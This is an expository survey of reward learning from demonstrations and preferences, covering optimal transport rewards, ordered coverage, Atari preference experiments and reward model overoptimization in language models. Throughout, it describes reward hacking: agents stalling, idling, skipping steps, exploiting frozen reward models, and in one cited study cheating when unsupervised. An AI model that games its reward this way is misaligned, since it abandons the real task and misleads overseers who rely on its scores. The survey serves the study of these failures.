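Exact plans are slow to compute for long recordings, so most methods add a term that favors spread-out plans, which a fast algorithm can find. The survey notes that this smoothing makes the transport cost nonzero even when an attempt is identical to the demonstration, so training keeps adjusting a policy that already matches. Computing each recording's transport cost to itself and subtracting the average of the two removes this offset, but many methods skip that step.

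### A greedy plan and labels for old recordings

The optimal plan depends on the whole attempt, so the learner gets no reward until the attempt is over. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) instead uses an approximation that gives a reward at each step. It treats the expert's states and actions as holes of limited capacity and the learner's as piles of dirt. Each time a new pile appears, the algorithm moves it to the nearest holes that still have room.

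This greedy plan can be worse than the optimal one. In the paper's example, with three states each on a line, the greedy plan costs 7 and the optimal plan costs 5. These totals result if, for instance, the expert's states are at 1, 7 and 10 and the learner's are at 0, 8 and 5, in that order. The greedy plan sends 0 to 1 and 8 to 7, each at a cost of 1, and then must send 5 to 10 at a cost of 5. The optimal plan also sends 0 to 1, but it sends 8 to 10 and 5 to 7, each at a cost of 2. The greedy cost is never lower than the true transport cost, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the distance.

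The reward is 5 · exp(−cost), with the cost rescaled for the length of the task and the number of state and action variables. On a simulated humanoid, the method scored above 7,000 using only every twentieth step of one demonstration. A score of 5,000 corresponds to standing, so this humanoid ran. Dadashi and colleagues also tried 729 settings of the discriminator method from Kostrikov's group on the same body, with eleven demonstrations, and only seven scored above 1,000. The discriminator method did better on Reacher and learned faster on HalfCheetah and Ant.

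Two ablations show which parts of the target matter. When Dadashi and colleagues gave every hole unlimited capacity, so that the learner could keep filling the same one, performance dropped significantly on three of the six bodies. When they stopped rescaling each variable by how much it varies in the demonstrations, which changed only the distance between states, performance dropped on every body except Hopper.

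The reward is always positive, so it has the survival bias described earlier for discriminator rewards. Dadashi and colleagues therefore ended the episode in a door-opening task when the door opened, and used the same kind of "episode over" state as Kostrikov's group.

Chang and colleagues found the greedy shortcut unreliable when the demonstrations contain no actions. With one demonstration on HalfCheetah, it reached 1% of the expert's score, while their own method, which computes a full plan, reached 105%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the greedy plan may not explain the whole gap.

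Optimal transport can also add rewards to existing recordings. In *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took large collections of unlabeled attempts of mixed quality, computed a transport plan between each attempt and one good demonstration, and labeled every step with the resulting reward. A standard algorithm then learned a policy from the labeled recordings without further practice. Over nine walking and running datasets, the policies scored 685.5 in total, compared with 692.4 when the same algorithm used the true rewards. With ten demonstrations, the total was 694.3.

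Luo and colleagues also tested a learned reward from a network trained to contrast the demonstration with the unlabeled attempts. Its scores totaled 588.5 and were much less consistent than those for transport. On one Hopper dataset it scored 29.7, compared with 93.2 for transport, though it scored higher than transport on some other datasets. The network is closer to a discriminator than to a reward model fitted to human preferences, so the result is weak evidence about such reward models.

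These conditions make it easy to use a distance as a reward. The policy learns from fixed recordings, so it cannot try new behavior to see what scores well. Running repeats a short cycle, and the state includes velocities, so there is little room for a transport plan to match events out of order.

### The wrong order at zero cost

In many jobs for a robot arm, order is most of the task. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, show that the transport cost ignores it. Let a demonstration visit positions 0, 1 and 2, and let the learner visit 2, 1 and 0. The cost matrix is

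| | Demo at 0 | Demo at 1 | Demo at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, step 1, at 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner, step 2, at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner, step 3, at 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The optimal plan puts a share of ⅓ on each zero along the rising diagonal. The transport cost and the reward at every step are therefore zero, the same as for a learner that visits 0, 1 and 2 in the right order. The plan ignores the order of frames, and the two recordings contain the same frames.

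The guarantee for smooth rewards still holds here, since any reward that depends only on single frames is the same for both attempts. But the true reward depends on whether the arm picked up the tool *before* it pushed the bottle, and the guarantee doesn't cover rewards that depend on history.

Chang and colleagues partly fix this by matching pairs of consecutive states instead of single states. The demonstration then consists of the moves 0→1 and 1→2, and the reversed attempt of 2→1 and 1→0. If the distance between two moves is the distance between their starts plus the distance between their ends, each move in the demonstration is at distance 2 from each move in the reversed attempt, so the optimal transport distance is also 2.

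The remedy accounts for only one step at a time. Suppose a robot starts at rest at position 0, does a job at 1, returns to 0, does a job at 2 and returns again, visiting 0, 1, 0, 2, 0. A learner that does the jobs in the opposite order visits 0, 2, 0, 1, 0. Both make the same four moves, so the transport cost is again zero.

### Stalling and dawdling

*Dynamic time warping*, a much older method that Sakoe and Chiba (1978) applied to spoken words, does respect order. It matches the first frames of both recordings, matches the last frames, and in between never moves backward in either. *COLLAGE* (2025) gives the standard recursion for the cost D(i, j) of aligning the first i frames of one recording with the first j of the other:

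D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

The reversed attempt now has a total distance of 4, because its first frame, at 2, has to match 0, and its last frame, at 0, has to match 2. But warping drops the other useful constraint: any number of learner frames may match the same demonstration frame, so waiting at a frame that matches perfectly adds nothing to the total.

Suppose a fast demonstration has frames at positions 0, 1 and 5, and a learner has eight steps and can move one position per step. If the learner goes straight to 5 and stays there, it passes through 2, 3 and 4, which are 1, 2 and 1 away from the nearest demonstration frame, for a total distance of 4. If it moves to 1 and stays there, only its last frame, which has to match 5, adds any distance, and the total is also 4. If it stays at 1 and moves one position toward 5 on the last step, the total is 3, which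 is less than for finishing the task. Discounting favors stalling even more, because a stalled learner's penalty comes at the end.

The problem comes from the difference in speed. If the video had also contained frames at 2, 3 and 4, finishing would have a transport cost of 0 and staying at 1 would have a cost of 10. Even then, a learner could wait at 1 and finish at the last moment without raising the transport cost.

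*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) keeps the transport plan but adds timing. Learner frame t can be matched only to demonstration frames within a fixed window around t, and each cost is averaged over a few neighboring frames to reduce noise. A narrow window rules out the reversed match. However, the marginal constraints still require the learner to spend the same amount of time on every demonstration frame, which is a poor target when the video speeds up or pauses.

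Suppose the demonstration has frames at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the learner is again limited to eight steps of one position each. Optimal transport has to assign two learner frames to each demonstration frame.

| Learner | Positions | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 9 |
| Lingers at the early frames | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

No route has a lower sum than the second one, yet the second one never reaches the goal. A wider window would not help, because both attempts already move in the demonstrated order. The best plan is the same with or without a window, so plain transport has the same flaw.

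In all of these failures, the wrong behavior minimizes the distance itself. The examples contain no learned reward, and the positions on the line describe the state completely, so network error can't explain the failures. In the ordering example, the right and wrong behaviors tie at the minimum, so training doesn't favor either. In the other two, the right behavior has a larger distance than the wrong one, so a policy that starts out correct would get worse at the task as training improved its score.

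The ordering failure fits the hypothesis that a distance misses whatever its feature map omits, since the feature map here omits order. Dawdling is a different problem. It arises because the target includes the share of time spent near each frame, which nobody cares about, and a policy can score better on that share by giving up the task.

### Rewarding ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues replace the plan with a score for having visited all the demonstration's frames in order. They first turn each distance into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the learner at step t is at demonstration frame j:

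P(t, j) = exp(−λ · c(t, j))

The coverage C(t, j) then measures how well the learner has visited frames 1 to j, in order, by step t:

C(t, j) = max{ C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }

The first term preserves the learner's existing coverage. The second gives credit for being at frame j now, multiplied by the coverage of all the frames before it. For the first frame, coverage is the highest P so far. The reward at step t is C(t, n−1) · P(t, n), so the learner must have covered all the earlier frames and be at the last frame at that moment. Without the second requirement, it could reach the last frame once, leave, and still be rewarded.

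For the demonstration 0, 1, 2 with λ = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

| Step | In order: position | Coverage of frames 1–2 | Reward | Reversed: position | Coverage of frames 1–2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.42 | | | 0.24 |

The reversed learner starts at the goal but earns almost nothing there because it has almost no coverage of the earlier frames. The other exploits also stop working. With frames at 0, 1 and 5, a learner that stalls at 1 earns about 0.02 per step, while one that goes to 5 earns 1 for each step there. Learners are no longer penalized for moving fast, and they earn more by arriving early.

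### Tests on an arm and a humanoid

Huey and colleagues tested the rewards on ten tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pushing a bottle with a stick. Each task had one demonstration video. They kept the first fifth of the video at its original speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. The reward was computed only from video frames, using features from a standard image-recognition network, though the policy received the true state of the simulation. The score is the number of steps on which the task is in its finished state, divided by the expert's number.

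They also made four tasks in which a simulated humanoid must stand and move its arms into a pose shown by ten frames. The score for these tasks is the number of successful steps out of 120. A humanoid that has to keep its balance cannot follow the frames at an even pace, so these demonstrations are misaligned from the start.

| Reward | Meta-World, altered speed | Meta-World, original speed | Humanoid |
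|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Plain transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| Time-windowed transport | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| Hand-written subgoal tracker | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| Ordered coverage only | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| Ordered coverage after pretraining | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

The main results are increases over time-windowed transport, from 0.11 to 0.50 on the arm and from 6.55 to 43.3 on the humanoid. Plain transport was the stronger baseline on the humanoid, and the gain over it was about threefold, compared with the 6.6-fold gain reported in the paper's abstract.

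Plain transport did quite well at the original speed, although it ignores order. In many of these tasks the steps can probably happen in only one order anyway, since an arm can't open a door before it reaches the handle. Changing only the speed of the video cut the score from 0.47 to 0.04, which suggests that the equal-time constraint hurt performance more than ignoring order did.

Each failure appeared in the training runs. In the stick task, plain transport matched late frames of the video to early frames of the attempt. An arm trained with dynamic time warping got stuck partway through pulling a lever, and one trained with the time-windowed reward opened a door so slowly that it ran out of time. The average scores don't show how often training found such an exploit and how often it made no progress.

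Ordered coverage needs pretraining because it gives a learner partial credit for coming close to a frame. The learner may therefore earn more reward by rushing past a difficult step than by completing it. On the stick task, an arm trained only with ordered coverage went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. The arm started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the grasping frames without picking it up.

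Huey and colleagues therefore trained with the time-windowed reward for the first half of the run and with ordered coverage for the second. The windowed reward makes the arm spend equal time attempting each step, which is a poor goal but a useful starting point. At the original speed, this raised the average from 0.33 to 0.57. At altered speed, the average hardly changed, though the stick task improved from 0.46 to 1.25. The humanoid learned almost nothing from the windowed reward, so pretraining wasted half the run and the score fell from 62.7 to 43.3. Whether pretraining helps depends on how badly the first reward fails, which a developer may not know in advance.

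Some newer systems also restrict which frames can match. *ReGIL* (2026) aligns each part of an attempt with a nearby part of the demonstration instead of solving one plan for the whole recording. *HOST* (2026) aligns a human video with a robot's recorded motion, without letting the alignment run backward, and uses the result to choose which part of that motion the policy should learn to predict. The alignment supplies targets for supervised learning rather than a reward for the policy to maximize.

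### Which frames count as close

The discussion so far takes the distances between frames as given. They are exact for points on a line, but for video they come from a feature map. Zhu and colleagues survey uses of transport in imitation learning and find the same main failure across them. The rewards become misleading when the measure of distance between states is poor or the alignment in time is weak. They illustrate the first cause with two problems that have the same starting points and destinations and differ only in the cost matrix. This difference changes the optimal plan, and therefore which behavior counts as a good match.

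The arm experiments show how this happens with images. With the altered videos, no method learned to push a small cylinder to a target, and the best score was 0.07. At the original speed, plain transport scored best, at only 0.25. The cylinder takes up few pixels, so the distances are noisy. When ordered coverage failed on other tasks, the arm typically made the right overall motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The arm fills much more of the picture than the gap between its fingers and a stick, so the features mostly capture the arm.

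This also means the arm loses little credit for skipping steps. Suppose it never grasps the stick, but each of ten grasping frames is still only 0.05 away in feature space. With λ = 1, the value used in the experiments, each frame multiplies the coverage by 0.95, so the arm keeps 60% of the credit for the grasp.

A learned feature map can also fail in the way the toy example suggested reward models would. Standard image features were too noisy for the humanoid, so Huey and colleagues trained a network on 9,038 images to estimate its joint positions. When the humanoid began to fall, its poses were unlike those in the training images, and the network estimated that it was still upright. The computed distance to the demonstration was therefore small, and the falling robot earned a high reward. The researchers fixed this by training another network to recognize unfamiliar images and scaling down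 the reward for them. They also added a hand-written reward for staying upright.

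## Atari games: demonstrations, human comparisons, and both

A reward model has the same problem as the humanoid's pose network, because an improving policy keeps producing behavior that nobody has judged. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind encountered this problem in 2017 and 2018, when they trained agents to play Atari games using comparisons of short clips. Each game has a built-in score, so the researchers could hide it from the agent during training and use it afterward as the true reward.

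### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained an agent and a reward model at the same time. Three processes ran in parallel:

1. The agent plays, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long. A person marks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them.
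3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of play, and a clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the sum of those rewards. The person does not say which moment made a clip better, so the comparisons constrain only the sums.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing. The method also works for behavior that nobody can demonstrate. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which were collected in less than an hour.

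One variation collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Early in training, an agent loses nearly every point, so the clips probably showed very few won points. The reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but it could learn little about scoring.

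### One expert and nine games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to this loop. An expert game tester recorded three to nine play-throughs of each of nine games, or 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings. It then trained for 50 million steps on the learned reward, while a penalty still pushed it toward the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited.

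The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over training at a declining rate. In most runs, a program labeled each comparison by checking which clip had earned more game points, so the researchers could study the method without human error.

The table gives average scores. The imitation column comes from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues' *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which trained a similar imitation-only agent on the same recordings. The "both" column includes extra, automatically generated comparisons that rank the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. In the last column, the agent had the demonstrations and the real game score.

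| Game | Expert | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Both | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
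| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Comparisons let the agent outscore the expert in games where the expert was weak. The expert lost at Pong by 8 points on average, while the agents won by 19. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on comparisons alone scored 1,600 points, about twice the expert's best of 803. The Breakout scores also exceeded the expert's best of 79, but they varied a lot between runs, largely depending on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, which the expert never did.

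Demonstrations mattered most in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most pairs of clips contain no points, so most comparisons are ties. Even a perfect reward would not have been enough, because the agents also needed a way to reach the rewarding states, which the demonstrations supplied. Hester and colleagues trained agents on the real score without demonstrations, and these averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye. In Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

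In Enduro, though, demonstrations hurt performance because the penalty kept pushing the agent to imitate a worse driver. When Ibarz and colleagues phased the penalty out during training, performance improved in Enduro but worsened in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As in the toy blend of a reward and a distance, the right weight depends on how good the exemplars are. Rohin Shah (2018), writing in the *Alignment Newsletter*, was somewhat surprised that the method favored demonstrations when the two sources conflicted, since people are probably more reliable at comparing than at demonstrating. He suggested detecting the conflicts and following the comparisons in those cases.

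The imitation column is weak evidence about how well distance objectives can do at best, because imitation alone did worse than the demonstrator in all 42 games that Hester and colleagues tested. They found that the network often could not predict the expert's actions even on the recordings it had trained on. The discriminator method, which did well on the walking bodies, did no better on Atari. When Brown and colleagues ran it on eight games, it averaged 0.28 points in Breakout and lost every point in Pong.

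Comparisons also have a weakness because they don't record how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to one worth 11 as when it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this made it hard to learn that rescuing divers and bringing them to the surface is worth much more than shooting enemies. The agents never learned to surface. The researchers had also hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which the extra shooting time outweighed.

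### What the human labelers rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the method with human contractors. Their labels worked about as well as the program's in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Part of the gap came from carelessness, as 5–10% of the human labels were mistakes, and the rest came from labelers who rewarded something other than the score.

In Pong and Breakout, the people comparing clips cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. More comparisons from the same people would not have corrected these behaviors, since the reward model had learned what they preferred.

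Labelers can also help by rewarding behavior that the game's score does not. In Christiano and colleagues' Enduro experiments, labelers rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score.

### Freezing a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether an already trained reward model would train a new agent faster. They took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves, one run per game, show the predicted reward climbing while the true score collapses.

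The agents had found loopholes, which the paper shows in videos and attributes to badly timed rewards. The learned reward matched the score well over 1,000 steps of play but less well over 25 steps, the length of one clip.

To see why timing matters, suppose picking up a key is worth 1 point, and in every labeled clip the agent reaches for the key and then takes it. A model that gives 0.5 for reaching and 0.5 for taking produces the correct total for every clip that contains both. Only a clip that ended between the two could expose the error. An agent that reaches for the key and pulls back 100 times would earn a predicted reward of 50 and a true score of 0.

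Such a loophole tends to close while the reward model is still being trained, much as it does with a discriminator. The behavior appears in new clips, the labeler does not prefer it, and the model lowers the reward for it. Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they saw persistent exploits only with frozen reward models.

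To train a good agent, the reward model therefore only had to be accurate for what the agent was doing at the time, and new comparisons kept it accurate. To surpass the expert, an agent has to go beyond the demonstrations into situations where only the learned reward guides it, so somebody has to keep checking that reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a reward model should ideally be accurate in states the agent has never visited, so that it encourages good exploration and discourages bad. They describe loopholes as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

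The frozen test fits the hypothesis that learned rewards extrapolate badly, but Ibarz and colleagues report a collapse in only three of the nine games. These were the three games they had chosen because exploration is difficult in them.

### Later tests of fixed rewards

Later work shows that agents trained on a fixed reward model can succeed, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. Brown and colleagues trained reward models on ranked play-throughs and never updated them, yet most of their agents outscored the best play-through. In Q*bert, the agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, although the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the fixed reward was higher for long games that neither side won or lost by much, a less extreme form of the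 endless volleys seen in 2017.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also found an incorrect learned reward that happened to work, this time in a small grid world where the true reward was for reaching and covering a goal block. The learned reward still trained a good agent, even after the researchers added a second goal block. But in a world containing an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would have failed completely by sending the agent to that object.

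A policy can exploit a learned reward without playing the game well. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), a Breakout policy that never released the ball had a predicted return of 6,256 and a true score of 0. Its predicted reward was only about 0.06 per step, but this added up over the 99,994 steps before the emulator timed out. This resembles the survival bias in discriminator rewards.

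The method in that paper infers many reward functions that fit the rankings, rather than one. Under the most pessimistic 5% of them, the idle policy's return was −135 or lower, worse than that of a policy that scored 2 points on average, so the disagreement between reward functions was a warning sign. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) found a similar idle exploit in Seaquest. Adding a single ranked example of doing nothing was enough to rank that policy correctly.

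McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) reported a more surprising result in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, where they repeated the frozen test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. They trained the original agent for between 1 and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons constant. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model ran worse.

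Their explanation is that a skilled agent supplies mostly clips of good running. A new agent begins by flailing, and the reward model was trained on few comparisons that show how to get from flailing to running. A frozen reward can therefore fail at the start of training as well as at the end, and it may be unreliable even for ordinary beginner's behavior. This might also help explain Brown and colleagues' success, since their play-throughs came from successive stages of an agent's training. McKinney and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in their small grid worlds, so it may not be general.

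In one of those grid worlds, the agent earned reward for staying in an inner room, and the comparisons included little of the outer room. With a single reward network, some new agents scored near zero because the network wrongly gave high rewards to places that rarely appeared in the comparisons. Averaging five networks removed these failures because the networks' errors partly canceled out. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the difference.

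Updating the reward model helps only if the new labels are sound. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents that observe a flawed reward during training. A reward model that kept learning from that reward unfiltered would have learned the flaw, so the researchers froze it early for this comparison. The frozen model was good enough where the early data had already captured the true reward, but it led to reward hacking and collapse in a task that tests whether an agent cheats when its supervisor is absent.

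*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to learn a correction to a flawed reward, then trains new policies on the corrected version. The repairs usually held up, even under longer training. The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used.

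## Language models trained too hard on a reward model

Three of the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments failed, but one run per game was too few to show how much optimization a reward model can withstand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for language models by tracking the true reward as it rose and then fell. Its models were tiny by current standards, but researchers still compare new results with its fitted curves.

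### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve requires measuring the true reward at many points, and detecting small differences in quality takes many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the *gold* reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

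The policy was a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged.

This set-up omits labelling error, because the proxy learns from labels that match the gold score perfectly, whereas human labels often differ from what people want. The gold and proxy models may also share blind spots, which would make the proxies look more robust than they would be if people replaced the gold model.

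To put all runs on one scale, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, a formula gives it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It can be derived by giving each reply a rank u, the share of the starting policy's replies that score lower. The starting policy produces every rank equally often. The best of n replies has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected replies, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If no two replies tie, it depends only on n, whatever the prompt or the reward model.

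### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward, measured from its starting level, against d, the square root of the KL divergence. In the toy example, the KL divergence grew with the square of the policy's shift, so d is a natural measure of how far the policy has moved. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

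The coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends downward. Each method has its own fitted values.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about n = 148.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
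| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten draws already give 83% of the largest possible gain. After its peak, the gain declines slowly, reaching zero only at d = 4, or about 24 million draws. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

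Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the decline well.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With the same coefficients, that would be at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did need far more KL divergence than best-of-n, first to improve the policy and then to make it worse. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's replies. Each step of reinforcement learning adds to the changes made by earlier steps, and some of those changes are unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A KL divergence of 10 nats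 can therefore represent different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 replies, the best by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a reply about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

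### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models tolerated more optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients, a and b, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same and b fell. In the best-of-n formula, the peak gain is a²/(4b), so halving b with a fixed doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

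More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. After 2,000 comparisons the average loss was 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

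Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. On average, the gold score then rises by half as much as the proxy score. Such noise makes optimization less effective, but it never makes the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the relation between proxy and gold changes as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns from its data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length where it no longer helps. They expect this kind of failure to account for most of b, though they did not check which features their proxies relied on. The straight-line reward in the toy example fails in the same way.

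If so, fresh comparisons should help, as they did in the Atari games. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward if the coefficients stay the same after each retraining. They did not test this prediction.

### The curves with newer models

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They mainly wanted to know how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. They found that the true gain grows as the square root of the KL budget or of log M, whichever is smaller.

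If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, moving the policy by K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect reward model. This accounts for why reward initially rises linearly with d. Under the same assumption, a cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41) when rewards are measured in standard deviations.

The other half comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. In this model, the comparisons carry no information about any other reply, so choosing a reply outside the compared set gains nothing on average.

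The ideal proxy in their theory never causes a decline. It gives each reply its expected reward given the comparisons, so a reply that no comparison covers gets an average score. Beyond a certain budget, more optimization stops helping. A neural network doesn't default to the average, and may score an unfamiliar reply very highly. The observed decline, where the ideal proxy would produce a plateau, is therefore further evidence that extrapolation is the cause.

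Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each reward model, found the best n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results for that proxy therefore don't clearly distinguish √(log M) from log M, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit was weaker but the pattern persisted.

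Under this rule, a developer with a hundred times as many comparisons can justify a KL budget about 4.6 nats larger. The rule does not give the budget itself, which depends on how much a comparison made for one prompt reveals about replies to other prompts.

### The same hump without a reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. It starts from a fact about the standard recipe, which maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best possible policy under that recipe multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Conversely, any policy π is the best one for the reward

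β · log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

up to a constant that is the same for every reply to a prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts π until it predicts the judges' choices.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump when they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rate well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about equally well.

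With a loose KL budget, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of the first pass. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. Since a DPO policy is also its own reward model, this agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for larger proxy reward models.

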